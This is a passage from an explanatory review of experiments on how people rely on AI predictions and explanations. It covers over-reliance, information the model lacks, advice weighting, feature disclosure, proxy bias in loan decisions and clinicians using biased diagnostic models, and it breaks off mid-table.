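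Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as an average participant. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the entrance test for American law schools. The explanations highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI for reviews, and were short written arguments for the logic questions. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and confidence, but no explanation.

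In every task, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Explanations did not increase this benefit. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so accuracy often rose on the cases that the AI got right and fell on those that it got wrong. The two changes roughly cancelled out. For a task with two possible answers, the net effect is

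$$\Delta\text{accuracy}=p\,\Delta_{\text{right}}-(1-p)\,\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of cases that the AI gets right, and $\Delta_{\text{right}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$ are the increases in how often people accept right and wrong answers. In a hypothetical experiment, an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without explanations, people accept 85% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, so they get 68 + 10 = 78 cases right. With explanations, they accept 90% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones, so they get 72 + 6 = 78 right. Accuracy hasn't changed, but people now accept 14 wrong answers instead of 10. An experiment that reports only overall accuracy can therefore miss a rise in over-reliance.

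Bansal and colleagues also tried to change the explanations to reduce over-reliance. In a pilot, highlighting the words for both positive and negative sentiment raised over-reliance less than highlighting only the words that supported the AI's answer, presumably because people saw some evidence against it. A later version, which showed the opposing evidence only when the AI was unsure, did not significantly improve accuracy over the other explanations.

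The two studies had different results on whether explanations increase over-reliance. Alufaisan and colleagues found no change in how often people followed the AI, while Bansal and colleagues found that people followed it more. It is hard to say why, because the tasks and types of explanation differed. Neither group found that explanations made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants could also see everything the AI used, including the full text of each review, and people would have even less information for judging its answers if a variable were missing.

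### How people decide to reject a prediction

Accuracy figures don't show what people were thinking when they accepted a wrong answer. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud. Half judged from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Participants did 16 cases alone, then went through them again with an AI's predictions, six of which were wrong.

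For eight of the cases they saw a feature-based explanation that LIME had produced, in the form of a bar chart or highlighted words. For the other eight they saw the two most similar cases from the AI's training data, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer. The average accuracy was:

| | Income | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Person alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| Person with AI and feature-based explanations | 60.6% | 64.4% |
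| Person with AI and similar examples | 71.1% | 71.2% |

When the AI was wrong, people given feature-based explanations were about 23 percentage points less accurate on each task than they had been alone, although the drop on the income task could be due to chance (p = 0.09). With example-based explanations, they did about as well on these cases as they had alone. Only 13 people did each task, and most had experience with machine learning, so Chen and colleagues call these figures exploratory. No group saw the AI's predictions without an explanation, so the predictions themselves may have caused part of the drop.

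From the recordings, Chen and colleagues identified three kinds of intuition that led people to overrule the AI. Sometimes people already had a strong view of the answer. One participant knew that long-distance truck drivers can earn good money and ignored a prediction that suggested otherwise. Sometimes people disagreed with the weight the explanation gave a feature, for instance because they thought it gave age too much importance. Sometimes they saw signs that the AI was unreliable on the case in front of them.

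Feature-based explanations could weaken people's own views. One participant said the highlighted words made them "think less", even when the words were uninformative. In eight income cases, participants were right on their own, then switched to the AI's wrong answer after seeing a bar chart. In five of these, they said their intuition was weak and deferred to the AI. In the other three, they agreed with the explanation but had looked at only some of its features. In four biography cases, participants accepted the wrong prediction even though they objected to the highlighted words, for example because the words seemed meaningless. Other participants rejected correct predictions because they disliked the exact weight of one feature.

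The charts also gave people fewer recognisable signs that a prediction was unreliable than the examples did. When the features pushing a prediction up nearly balance those pushing it down, the AI is close to changing its answer. By Chen and colleagues' measure, the bars or highlights were nearly balanced in 41 of the 78 decisions where the AI was wrong, and in 23 of the 130 where it was right. Balance was therefore a useful warning, but few participants noticed it. The examples gave a warning that was much easier to read, because people could see that the AI had been wrong about a similar person. Both examples showed such a mistake in only 23 of the 78 decisions where the AI was wrong, but in none of the 130 where it was right.

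Another reason examples might help with missing variables is that they include actual outcomes, whereas a bar chart describes only the model. If the house-price tool showed the buyer two similar houses nearby that had sold for far less than it predicted, the buyer might suspect a problem with houses in that street. This would work only if the neighbouring houses had the same problem. However, Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which a different kind of example supported appropriate reliance less well than feature-based explanations did.

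### When checking costs less than solving the task

By 2023 many researchers saw over-reliance as a bias that explanations could not fix and might make worse. The main reply came from Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), who argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain by being right. If checking an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, many people will do neither and accept the AI's answer. On this view, the explanations in earlier experiments failed to reduce over-reliance because they saved people too little work.

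A simplified version of this account is that a person checks a prediction when

$$q\,d\,B>c$$

where $q$ is the chance that the AI is wrong, $d$ is the chance that a check would reveal the error, $B$ is the value of a right answer, and $c$ is the cost of checking in time and effort. If the AI is wrong a fifth of the time, a check always finds the error and a right answer pays 50 cents, then checking is worth up to 10 cents of effort. If a right answer pays one cent, checking is worth only a fifth of a cent.

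Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four possible exits could be reached from the start of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and its accuracy was usually 80%, about the same as that of people working alone. Some participants also saw an explanation, the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall somewhere. The researchers varied the effort needed to solve a maze by changing its size, from 10 by 10 squares to 50 by 50.

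In the first study, people who saw only the AI's suggestion over-relied on it more often in medium mazes than in easy ones. The highlighted route made no clear difference in easy or medium mazes, but in the hardest mazes it reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate. The account predicts this drop in over-reliance, because following a coloured line is much quicker than searching a maze of 2,500 squares.

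In the second study, participants got written directions such as "left, left, up, right" instead of a coloured line. The directions contained the same information but took far more effort to follow. Participants who got them accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the highlighted route, and about as many as people with no explanation. In the third study, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made the error obvious. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. The group was very small, but the result suggests that people will reject an answer they can plainly see is wrong.

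In the fourth study, people accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned a bonus of 50 cents than when it earned one cent. This matters for the many other experiments that paid a flat fee, because someone who earns $2.50 whatever they answer has much less reason to check than a buyer about to spend £250,000.

In the last study, the researchers measured how much people valued the explanations. Participants chose repeatedly between getting the AI's suggestion alone for 100 credits and getting the explanation as well for fewer credits. The researchers lowered the smaller reward each time someone chose it and raised it each time someone refused, to find how many credits each person would give up for the explanation. People gave up more credits when the explanation saved them more effort, about 17 more in medium mazes than in easy ones and about 19 more for highlighted routes than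 for written directions.

These results show that explanations can reduce over-reliance, but it is less clear how far they apply to feature-importance explanations. The highlighted route is effectively a proof, because it shows every step from the start to the exit and a reader can check each step against the walls. If the answer is wrong, the error must be somewhere along the route, so $d$ in the inequality is close to 1. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that other explanations, such as SHAP values, give only a rough idea of how a model reached its output and don't necessarily show whether the output is right.

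For a variable the model leaves out, $d$ is zero, no matter how quick and easy the bars are to read. Only a visit to the cellar would reveal the damp, and the bars don't make that visit any easier.

### Making people think first

Designers can also make it harder to accept a prediction without thinking. Medicine already uses checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose, and psychologists call such measures *cognitive forcing functions*. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replaced it with one that had less but tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and, as an explanation, gave the estimated carbohydrate reduction and similarity in flavour for each.

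One group saw the suggestion and explanation only after clicking a button. Another had to decide alone first and could then revise the answer. A third waited 30 seconds while seeing a message that the AI was processing the picture. Two comparison groups saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these also saw a note of the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The last group had no AI.

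Forcing people to think reduced over-reliance compared with showing the explanation immediately, but people still accepted some wrong suggestions on meals that they would have judged better on their own. They gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. A company that chooses its interface by user ratings would probably pick one that lets people accept more errors.

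People who enjoy mental effort, which psychologists measure as *need for cognition*, gained more from the forcing designs than people who don't. Buçinca and colleagues worry that such designs widen the gap between the two groups. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the designs also made people less likely to accept the AI's *correct* suggestions, so part of the drop in over-reliance came with more under-reliance. They fit these designs into their own account by suggesting that a forced delay or a first answer makes simply relying on the AI take more time or effort.

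For a person with private information, having to decide first seems more useful than having to wait. A buyer who must name a price before seeing the tool's estimate has a reason to inspect the house and will probably take the damp into account. This fits the third apartment experiment, where showing the coefficients no longer did harm when people estimated first. But estimating first only gets the buyer to use what they know. They still have to decide how far to move from their estimate towards £250,000, and a forcing function doesn't help with that.

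### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments published between 2018 and 2023. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (2026), Röber, Goedhart and colleagues tested a newer kind of explanation, again using house prices. They ran their study in early 2025 with 236 people, using realistic but synthetic data on Dutch houses and an AI that predicted prices from ten features. One group got no explanation, another got SHAP scores, and the other two got *counterfactual* explanations, which state what would have to be different for the model to predict something else.

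A point counterfactual gives one set of changed values, such as a living area of 95 square metres, at which the AI would have predicted €50,000 less. An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as 90 to 100 square metres. The range gives people a better idea of how the prediction changes with the feature, whereas a single value could leave them wondering whether 94 square metres would have the same effect.

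Participants first estimated the prices of 20 houses with the AI's prediction and their group's type of explanation on screen. People who got interval counterfactuals made smaller errors than people with no explanation, but those who got SHAP scores or point counterfactuals did not do significantly better. For another 20 houses, participants also guessed what the AI would predict. No type of explanation affected these guesses, although people got feedback after each guess.

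Finally, participants chose for each of 30 houses whether to estimate the price themselves or let the AI do it. A better score raised their chance of winning a gift card. People who had seen SHAP scores handed the decision to the AI about as often as people who had seen no explanation. Those who had seen interval counterfactuals did so significantly more often. The SHAP result differs from that of Bansal and colleagues, who found that highlighted words made people accept more answers, so feature-based explanations evidently don't increase reliance in every setting. But Röber and colleagues measured whether people would delegate a decision to the AI, whereas Bansal and colleagues measured whether they accepted a particular answer.

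Relying more on the AI isn't necessarily better. People tended to make larger errors when they estimated prices themselves than when they delegated to the AI, so delegating more would have helped on average. But Röber and colleagues did not vary the AI's accuracy, and they acknowledge that their study cannot show whether people's trust was warranted. They also slightly overstate their results when they present interval explanations as clearly superior. For the price estimates, interval explanations did better than no explanation, but the three types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another.

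In half of the final 30 cases, the researchers hid three of the ten features from participants. In those cases, every group chose the AI more than half the time, and the type of explanation no longer made a difference. This is the reverse of the buyer's problem with damp, because participants lacked information that the model was built to use. The experiment didn't test what happens when the person knows something that the model doesn't. Interval counterfactuals wouldn't directly help in that situation, since they too describe changes only in the model's own features.

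Chatbots have brought a different kind of explanation into everyday use. When someone asks why a house is worth £250,000, the chatbot writes a paragraph of reasons. This is more text from the same model, and it need not describe how the model arrived at the number. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such explanations made people rely more on the answers, including the wrong ones. This matches what Bansal and colleagues found with written arguments and highlighted words.

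People over-relied less when they noticed an inconsistency within an explanation, and when they had sources they could click on. An explanation is inconsistent if, for example, a chatbot says that one river is longer than another but gives a smaller figure for its length. People can see that error in the text, much as they can see that a false route in a maze crosses a wall. With sources, people relied less on incorrect answers and more on correct ones. Most of the earlier explanations had failed to produce both effects.

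Of the two cues, sources would help more than inconsistencies in spotting a missing variable. A paragraph that justifies £250,000 by floor area and year of construction can leave out damp without contradicting itself. But if the chatbot links to a surveyor's report on the house, the buyer may find the damp there, provided that the surveyor recorded it and the buyer opens the link.

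## Laboratory experiments: combining a prediction with information the model lacks

A buyer who has found the damp has information that the tool's prediction of £250,000 leaves out. The buyer has to combine the prediction with that information, and can give the damp too little weight or too much. Psychologists studied both mistakes decades before SHAP and LIME existed.

### The broken leg

In *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* (1957), the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a sociologist with an equation for predicting whether Professor X will go to the cinema tonight. The equation gives a probability of 90%, based on the professor's age, academic field and introversion. If the family doctor then mentions that Professor X has just broken his leg, the sociologist should obviously drop the equation.

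Broken legs are so rare that none appeared in the several hundred cases behind the equation, so no statistical method could have estimated their effect from those cases. The sociologist can still use the fact because everyone knows that serious injuries keep people at home. A doctor can also confirm the broken leg, and it will almost certainly prevent a cinema visit. Meehl thought that clinicians, who often overruled formulas because of a hunch about a patient, rarely had evidence this strong.

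*Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), by Dawes, Faust and Meehl, warns that people left to decide for themselves see too many exceptions. An invented example shows how this can reduce accuracy. The equation makes 100 predictions and gets 90 right. On one of the evenings it gets wrong, the professor has a broken leg. A colleague overrules the equation that evening and on ten others, for reasons that sound just as good but are irrelevant. The equation was right on nine of those ten, so the colleague has corrected two predictions and spoiled nine, and the score falls from 90 to 83. With two possible outcomes, overruling a formula improves accuracy only if the reason for doing so picks out cases where the formula is wrong more than half the time.

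Dawes, Faust and Meehl describe an experiment by Leli and Filskov in which clinicians seem to have overruled a statistical rule without good reason. The task was to diagnose progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests, and the rule got 83% of the new cases right. Experienced clinicians got 58% right from the same test results, and 75% when they also saw the rule's answers, so they would have done better by copying the rule. Because they had no information that the rule lacked, the experiment doesn't show how people act when they have a good reason to overrule it.

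The damp is harder to account for than the broken leg. The broken leg rules out the cinema, so the sociologist can ignore the 90% prediction. The buyer can still use the tool's prediction, because floor area and year of construction matter as much as before, but has to estimate how much the damp lowers the price.

### Causes missing from a list

Meehl's sociologist heard about the broken leg from a doctor, but often nobody mentions the missing fact, and people have to notice for themselves that a list is incomplete. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether they do. A fault tree is a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes, which engineers use to estimate how often a complex system will fail. Participants saw a tree of reasons why a car won't start and estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch, including a last branch for "all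 other problems". The researchers had removed three branches from the tree that some participants saw.

| Cause | Full tree | Pruned tree |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% |
| Starting system | 20% | removed |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% |
| Ignition system | 14% | removed |
| Other engine problems | 8% | 12% |
| Vandalism | 5% | removed |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% |

The three missing branches accounted for 39% of failures in the full tree. Anyone who noticed the omission should have added that 39% to "all other problems", raising it to 47%, but people gave it 14%. Their answers almost exactly match the result of scaling the remaining branches up to 100%, which gives 43%, 32%, 12% and 13%. When the researchers removed the other three named branches instead, "all other problems" got 23% when it should have had 61%. Experienced mechanics also underestimated what was missing, and asking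 people to consider how complete the tree was helped only partly.

The usual explanation is "out of sight, out of mind," meaning that people don't think of causes they aren't shown. Hirt and Castellan questioned this in *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm* (1988), arguing that people may reinterpret the remaining branches. Someone who sees no ignition branch may still think of a faulty spark plug but count it as an engine problem. People might also assume that the tree includes all the important causes, which would be reasonable if the experimenter hadn't removed some.

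Fox and Clemen's *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005) offers a third account, in which people start by dividing the total equally among the branches they see, then adjust too little for what they know. With seven branches, "all other problems" starts at 14%, and with four it starts at 25%. Fox and Clemen found this bias towards equal shares in several other tasks, where forgotten or ambiguous causes could not fully explain it. It was weaker among people who knew the subject well, though experts in decision analysis showed it too.

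These accounts suggest different remedies for the house buyer. If buyers don't think of damp, mentioning it should be enough. If they assume that the tool's designers covered everything important, they need to hear that the designers did not. A buyer who assumes that "year of construction" already accounts for damp is harder to help, because the year does carry some information about it. The equal-shares account matters less here, since a feature-importance chart supplies the shares. But most charts have no bar for "everything else", so readers have nowhere to assign weight to missing factors.

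### Leaving the model's part to the model

In *The Division of Labor Between Human and Computer in the Presence of Decision Support System Advice* (2002), Jones and Brown proposed a simple divide-and-conquer rule for people who know what the model leaves out: leave the information in the model to the model, and spend one's own effort on the rest. Instead of working out again what 20 extra square metres are worth, the buyer should start from £250,000 and estimate only the effect of the damp.

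The product whose shops moved it to the bottom shelf shows the rule at work. The algorithm knew only about advertising and forecast demand of 259, while the manager knew that bad display would reduce demand by 75. Under the rule, the manager's final forecast is

$$\text{final}=\text{algorithm}+\text{adjustment for what the algorithm lacks}$$

which gives 259 − 75 = 184, the best possible answer. A manager who misjudges the effect of the shelf as 60 arrives at 199. That is 15 too high, but it is still far better than 259, and the manager's opinions about advertising have not added any further error. For a product with an ordinary display the adjustment is zero, and the manager simply accepts the forecast.

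The rule is this simple only when the missing fact is unrelated to the listed ones. If advertising is a proxy for display, the forecast already assumes some level of display, and the manager must adjust only for the difference between that level and the actual one. The rule also gives little guidance when a missing fact changes the effect of the listed features. A third bathroom may be worth $350,000 in a large apartment and almost nothing in a one-bedroom apartment, so a person who knows the apartment's size has to reconsider the value the model assigns to the bathroom.

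### Averaging instead of adjusting

The experiments in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, which supplied the demand equation, tested what people do instead. Balakrishnan and colleagues expected them to make up their own forecast, look at the algorithm's, and settle somewhere in between:

$$\text{final}=(1-w)\times\text{own estimate}+w\times\text{algorithm's prediction}$$

Here $w$ is the weight on advice. Averaging like this is often sensible. If two people guess the weight of an ox, one will often guess too high and the other too low, so averaging their guesses cancels part of the error. The habit is called *naive advice weighting* because people use the same $w$ in every case, whether or not they have useful information that the algorithm lacks.

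Suppose the manager of the badly displayed product first estimates 200, the algorithm predicts 259, and the best answer is 184. Every average of 200 and 259 lies between them, so no weight from 0 to 1 can reach 184. Reaching it would require $w=-0.27$, which means moving away from the advice. If averaging were the only option, the manager would do best to ignore the algorithm, because the first estimate was already too high. Under divide and conquer, the same algorithm's prediction would be a good starting point.

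Even when an average can give the right answer, no single weight works in every case. In the next example, the manager knows how much display matters but always underestimates the effect of advertising, so each first estimate is 40 too low.

| | Ordinary display | Bottom shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's prediction | 259 | 259 |
| Manager's first estimate | 219 | 144 |
| Best answer | 259 | 184 |
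| Weight that reaches the best answer | 1 | 0.35 |
| Result with a weight of 0.5 | 239 (20 too low) | 201.5 (17.5 too high) |

With a weight of 0.5, the manager relies too little on the algorithm for the first product and too much for the second. Telling the manager to trust the algorithm more would not solve this, because a weight of 0.7 cuts the first error to 12 but raises the second to 40.5. A warning to trust it less would reduce the second error but increase the first.

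In the first study, 359 people saw the algorithm's predictions while forecasting demand for 20 products. People who had some products where private information mattered and others where it did not gave the algorithm nearly the same weight for both. Balakrishnan and colleagues calculate that weighting the algorithm this way raised prediction error by 20% to 61%.

The finding complicates the argument over whether people trust algorithms too much or too little, because the same person can do both within a minute. The average weight a person puts on advice would hide this. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* in *Management Science* states that human overrides often make predictions worse even when people know things that the algorithm doesn't, and the finding may help explain why. A company that sees poor overrides may conclude that its staff have nothing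 to add, when they have useful information but are diluting it.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper, describes a related difficulty. It models a person who has private information, receives an AI's recommendation and may combine the two imperfectly. Part of the AI's effect on the decision depends on how much it adds to what the person already knows. The paper also deals with *correlation neglect*, the mistake of treating two pieces of information as separate when they overlap. The manager's first estimate and the algorithm's prediction overlap because both take advertising into account. If both are high for a heavily advertised product, the manager may treat them as two separate reasons to expect high demand, even though both rest on the same advertising budget.

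### Telling people what the algorithm uses

To add what the model lacks, people need to know what information it already uses. In their second study, with 521 people, Balakrishnan and colleagues told some participants which variables the algorithm used. This is *feature disclosure*, which they call "feature transparency". It doesn't include how the algorithm combines its inputs, so a company could disclose the features of a model that nobody can interpret. Feature disclosure reduced prediction error by 25% and made people better at judging when to depart from the algorithm and when not to. Describing the algorithm's training data brought no significant improvement.

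That contrast makes sense if the participants' problem was naive advice weighting. Managers may learn from information about training data how good an algorithm is overall, which helps them choose one weight for all products. From a list of inputs, they learn that the algorithm has no data on the shelf, which matters only for products with an unusual display. But the result comes from one description of one set of training data, and a description that mentioned which columns the data lacked would amount to feature disclosure.

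The third study went further and tried to stop people from averaging at all, by encouraging them to use only their private information when deciding how far to depart from the algorithm, much as Jones and Brown had recommended. Error fell by 34%. The 25% and 34% reductions come from separate experiments, so the difference between them is only a rough guide to how much the additional guidance helped. Still, recognizing what the model lacks seems to be a separate skill from adjusting for it.

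A company can also divide the work between a manager and an algorithm by changing what it asks the manager. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* considers systems in which an algorithm makes the final prediction and uses human judgment as an input. Such a system would usually ask a manager for a complete forecast. The paper proposes asking only for the "private information adjustment", meaning how far the algorithm should move its forecast to account for information only the manager has. It proves, for simplified models of forecasting, that this makes predictions more accurate when people's judgments contain random error.

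The reason is easy to see if we write out what a complete forecast contains. A manager has to judge the effect of advertising, with some error $e_1$, and the effect of display, with another error $e_2$:

$$\text{complete forecast}=(\text{advertising effect}+e_1)+(\text{display effect}+e_2)$$

The algorithm already accounts for the advertising effect and can subtract it, but both errors remain. If the company asks only about display, the manager doesn't have to judge advertising, so $e_1$ does not arise. For the bottom-shelf product, the company would ask "how much should we take off 259?" instead of "how much will we sell?" A manager can answer that well only if they know which factors the 259 already reflects, so this approach also depends on feature disclosure.

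The method in Flicker's *Managerial Insight and "Optimal" Algorithms* (2025) requires less from managers. According to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, the manager gives a forecast, and the method converts it into a range of likely demand, corrected for the manager's biases. The company then uses that range to decide how much stock to order. In eight experiments, some of which gave people private information as pictures or sounds, the method did better than both people's own orders and the algorithms it was compared with. It suits a manager who can tell that a display looks bad but can't quantify the effect. The house buyer couldn't use it, because someone who buys one house has no record of past forecasts from which to estimate a bias.

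### Reminding people what the model cannot see

Disclosing a model's inputs is easy, but it worked less well in Holstein and colleagues' house-price experiment than it did with the demand forecasts. They recruited 664 people through an online research platform, Nextdoor, and Facebook groups for house buyers and property investors. Every participant saw eight facts about each house and a price predicted by a linear model. Participants priced 12 houses for practice, learning the actual price after each one, and then another 12 without feedback.

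The model used five of the eight facts and lacked the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of the house's materials and finish. The researchers chose these three because each was highly predictive of price on its own. The model's accuracy was about 70% without them and would have been about 81% with them. The missing features raised the predicted price for half of the houses and lowered it for the other half, so nobody could do well by always going above the model's prediction.

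One group got no message about the features the model lacked. A second group read a message once, at the start of the practice phase, naming the three missing features. The third group saw the same message with every house, and the screen highlighted the three features in yellow.

The repeated message changed how people used the information. Holstein and colleagues tried to reconstruct each person's price from the model's prediction and the three hidden features, and their error fell by almost half when people saw the repeated message. This drop came entirely from people with more experience of browsing for houses. Without the repeated message, these participants often relied on their own reading of all the facts, and some ignored the model completely. With it, more of them started from the model's price and adjusted it. Less experienced people, about three quarters of the sample, gave more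 weight to the rating of materials and finish when they saw the repeated message.

Neither message made people significantly more accurate. On average, participants came $17,841 closer to the true price than the model did, so they were using information that it lacked. Their advantage over the model was $17,466 with no message, $15,560 with the single early message and $20,226 with the repeated one, but the difference between the repeated message and no message was not statistically significant. No group priced houses without the model, so the experiment can't show whether the model helped people.

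Less experienced people who got the single early message made larger errors than those who got no message, and they tended to name higher prices. Holstein and colleagues suggest that knowing something was missing led these people to adjust the model's price in unhelpful ways, and that constant reminders of *which* features were missing prevented this. The result matters for any provider that plans to mention a system's missing inputs only once, in a training course or a manual, because that closely resembles the message that increased errors.

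Disclosure can also give people a reason to reject a model that is still useful. One experienced participant who had seen the early message wrote that the predictions "did not help" and gave the missing information as a reason. The model was 70% accurate, and the participant could have adjusted its price for the bathrooms instead of starting again.

Another participant described a better strategy: assume that the model took "an average stance" on the missing features, and adjust from there. This is almost the same as divide and conquer, but it doesn't account for proxies. One house was built in 2004 and had two full bathrooms. If newer houses usually have two, the model's price already includes most of the second bathroom's value through the year of construction, and adding the full value would count most of it twice.

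### Why disclosure helped in one experiment and not the other

Holstein and colleagues think their participants learned to use the hidden features without being told about them. Participants had only eight facts to consider, and after each practice house they could compare the model's price with the true one. One participant in the group without messages reported going above the model's price when the ratings were higher than 6, and below it otherwise. Across all groups, 80% of participants mentioned at least one hidden feature when they described their method. A message that repeats what most people have already worked out cannot improve their answers much. Holstein and colleagues expect messages to be more useful when there are many more features, since the important ones would be harder to find.

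The small number of features can't be the whole explanation, though. The demand forecasters had only two variables, fewer than the house buyers, and disclosure still helped them. Feedback is a more likely cause, because it let people discover the model's weaknesses by themselves. Buyers using a price tool seldom get such feedback. They see the tool's price for dozens of houses but learn the true value of very few, and only months later.

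The house buyers also had messier private information than the demand forecasters. They had three variables instead of one, and the message presented all three as equally important, although the heating was nearly useless. Adding just the materials rating and the number of bathrooms to the model closes almost the whole gap between 70% and 81%. People also had little chance to learn what the heating was worth, because ten of the 12 practice houses had the same kind. During practice, both kinds of message still led less experienced people to try using it. They had stopped by the second set of houses, presumably because the feedback had shown them that it didn't help. A list of everything a model lacks can therefore lead people to use details that don't matter, which is Meehl's worry about seeing too many broken legs.

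The message also only suggested that people "may want to" take the missing features into account. Unlike the third demand study, it did not discourage averaging. The lead of about $2,800 was not statistically significant, but it is compatible with a modest benefit from repeated reminders.

Neither set of experiments tested feature-importance charts. Participants learned the names of the variables that a model used or lacked, but nobody saw bars that divided a prediction among them. A chart lists features, so it might work like feature disclosure. But it also gives many numbers about those features, and in the apartment experiments people who saw such numbers corrected the model's mistakes less. These studies don't show which effect would be stronger.

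### When a listed feature stands in for a missing one

One experiment combined charts with disclosure, but to study fairness. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge whether loan applicants would repay on time. Participants saw an AI's prediction for each applicant, and some also saw a chart in which blue bars marked factors that pushed the prediction towards "complete" and red bars marked factors that pushed it towards "late". The researchers analysed answers from the 350 participants who passed attention checks.

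The researchers took real loans from the lending website Prosper, added a gender for each applicant, and made the women less likely to have repaid. An AI trained on this data learned to favour men. In one version it used gender directly. In the other it did not have gender, but it had the applicant's university, which was a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges. The chart in this version showed a bar labelled with the university's name, and people did not see the applicant's gender either.

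Everyone judged ten applicants, five women and five men. The AI predicted that two of the women and three of the men would repay. The researchers measured fairness by dividing the share of women that a participant approved by the share of men:

$$\text{parity}=\frac{\text{share of women approved}}{\text{share of men approved}}$$

For the AI, this ratio is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. American anti-discrimination practice counts a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of unfair treatment. Participants then learned that the AI had failed this test. Some participants in the university version also saw how strongly each university was associated with women or men, while the others got only a general warning about proxies, which gave the example of postal codes standing in for race. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

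| Comparison | AI used gender | AI used university |
|---|---|---|
| Chart against no chart, before any disclosure | More people noticed unfairness, but parity fell | No change in perceived fairness, and parity fell |
| After disclosure of the bias, without a chart | No significant change | No significant change; with the universities' links to gender as well, more people noticed unfairness but parity did not change |
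| After disclosure of the bias, with a chart | People approved more women, but parity did not change significantly | People rated the AI as less fair, and parity rose, with or without the universities' links to gender |
| Chart and disclosure together, against neither | More people noticed unfairness, but parity did not change significantly | The same |

The most troubling result is in the first row. A red bar labelled "gender" helped people see that the AI was unfair, yet as a group they approved fewer women than people without a chart did. The red bar beside a women's college had the same effect on approvals without making people more suspicious. Goyal and colleagues think that charts may help people rationalise a biased prediction instead of challenging it. Participants' comments fit this explanation. People without a chart judged universities by their own ideas of prestige, while some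 who had one wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college", apparently taking the direction of the bar as information about the school.

Accepting the AI's bias did not make people less accurate. Accuracy rose when people saw charts, and after disclosure it fell by about one percentage point among people who had charts and the university version. These results follow from the data, which the researchers built so that women were less likely to repay. The participants were therefore not over-relying in the narrow sense of accepting wrong answers, but they were accepting a pattern that a lender has legal and moral reasons not to use, which accuracy does not measure.

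Disclosure helped most when people had charts and the AI took the university into account. They could see how much the university counted, and the disclosure gave them a reason to discount it. But this mostly offset the harm from the charts. As the last row of the table shows, people with both a chart and a disclosure made no fairer decisions than people with neither, although they were more aware of the problem.

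Two features of the design limit what one can conclude from the second round. Every participant got some disclosure before it, so the effect of practice alone could not be measured. People without charts hardly changed their judgments after hearing only about the bias, which suggests that practice mattered little, but it may have mattered more for those learning to read a chart. The researchers also counted a "neutral" answer as agreement with the AI. After disclosure, many people answered "neutral" to an unfair prediction about a woman, so the parity figures did not reflect their doubts.

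Some participants kept following the explanation after they knew that the AI was biased. One agreed that a woman would repay late because she had "more negatives than positives", although the positives would have outweighed the negatives without the bar for gender. Another, who had also seen which universities were women's colleges, changed a prediction from "complete" to "late" for a similar reason. Both added up the bars in the chart, as its design encourages, without removing the one they had just been warned about. Another participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". People who had said at the start that they generally trusted AI also made less fair decisions, although disclosure reduced this difference.

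Others wanted to correct the AI but did not know how. Some couldn't remember which universities were women's colleges. One participant, who had received only the general warning about proxies, suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college and worried about discrimination, but wrote that they "don't quite know how to discern that from these charts".

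## Experiments with doctors and other professionals

Most participants in the experiments described so far were members of the public. Professionals ought to do better, because their knowledge of the field should help them recognise a prediction that makes no sense and think of causes that an explanation leaves out. Recognising the strange rule in the pneumonia data, for example, took medical knowledge about asthma. But experience does not guarantee success, since even experienced mechanics underestimated how much was missing from the fault tree.

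### When the explanation reveals the error

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. The participants read written case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the failure. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, accuracy was the number of correct diagnoses divided by the number of assessments.

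Each clinician judged two patients without AI and six with it. For three of the six, the predictions came from a standard model, and for the other three they came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, according to Malcom and Smith's article from the researchers' university, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. About half of the clinicians also saw a heat map, which marks the parts of the X-ray that influenced the prediction most. A heat map is a feature-importance explanation that uses regions of an image instead of named features.

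| | Accuracy | Change from no AI, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
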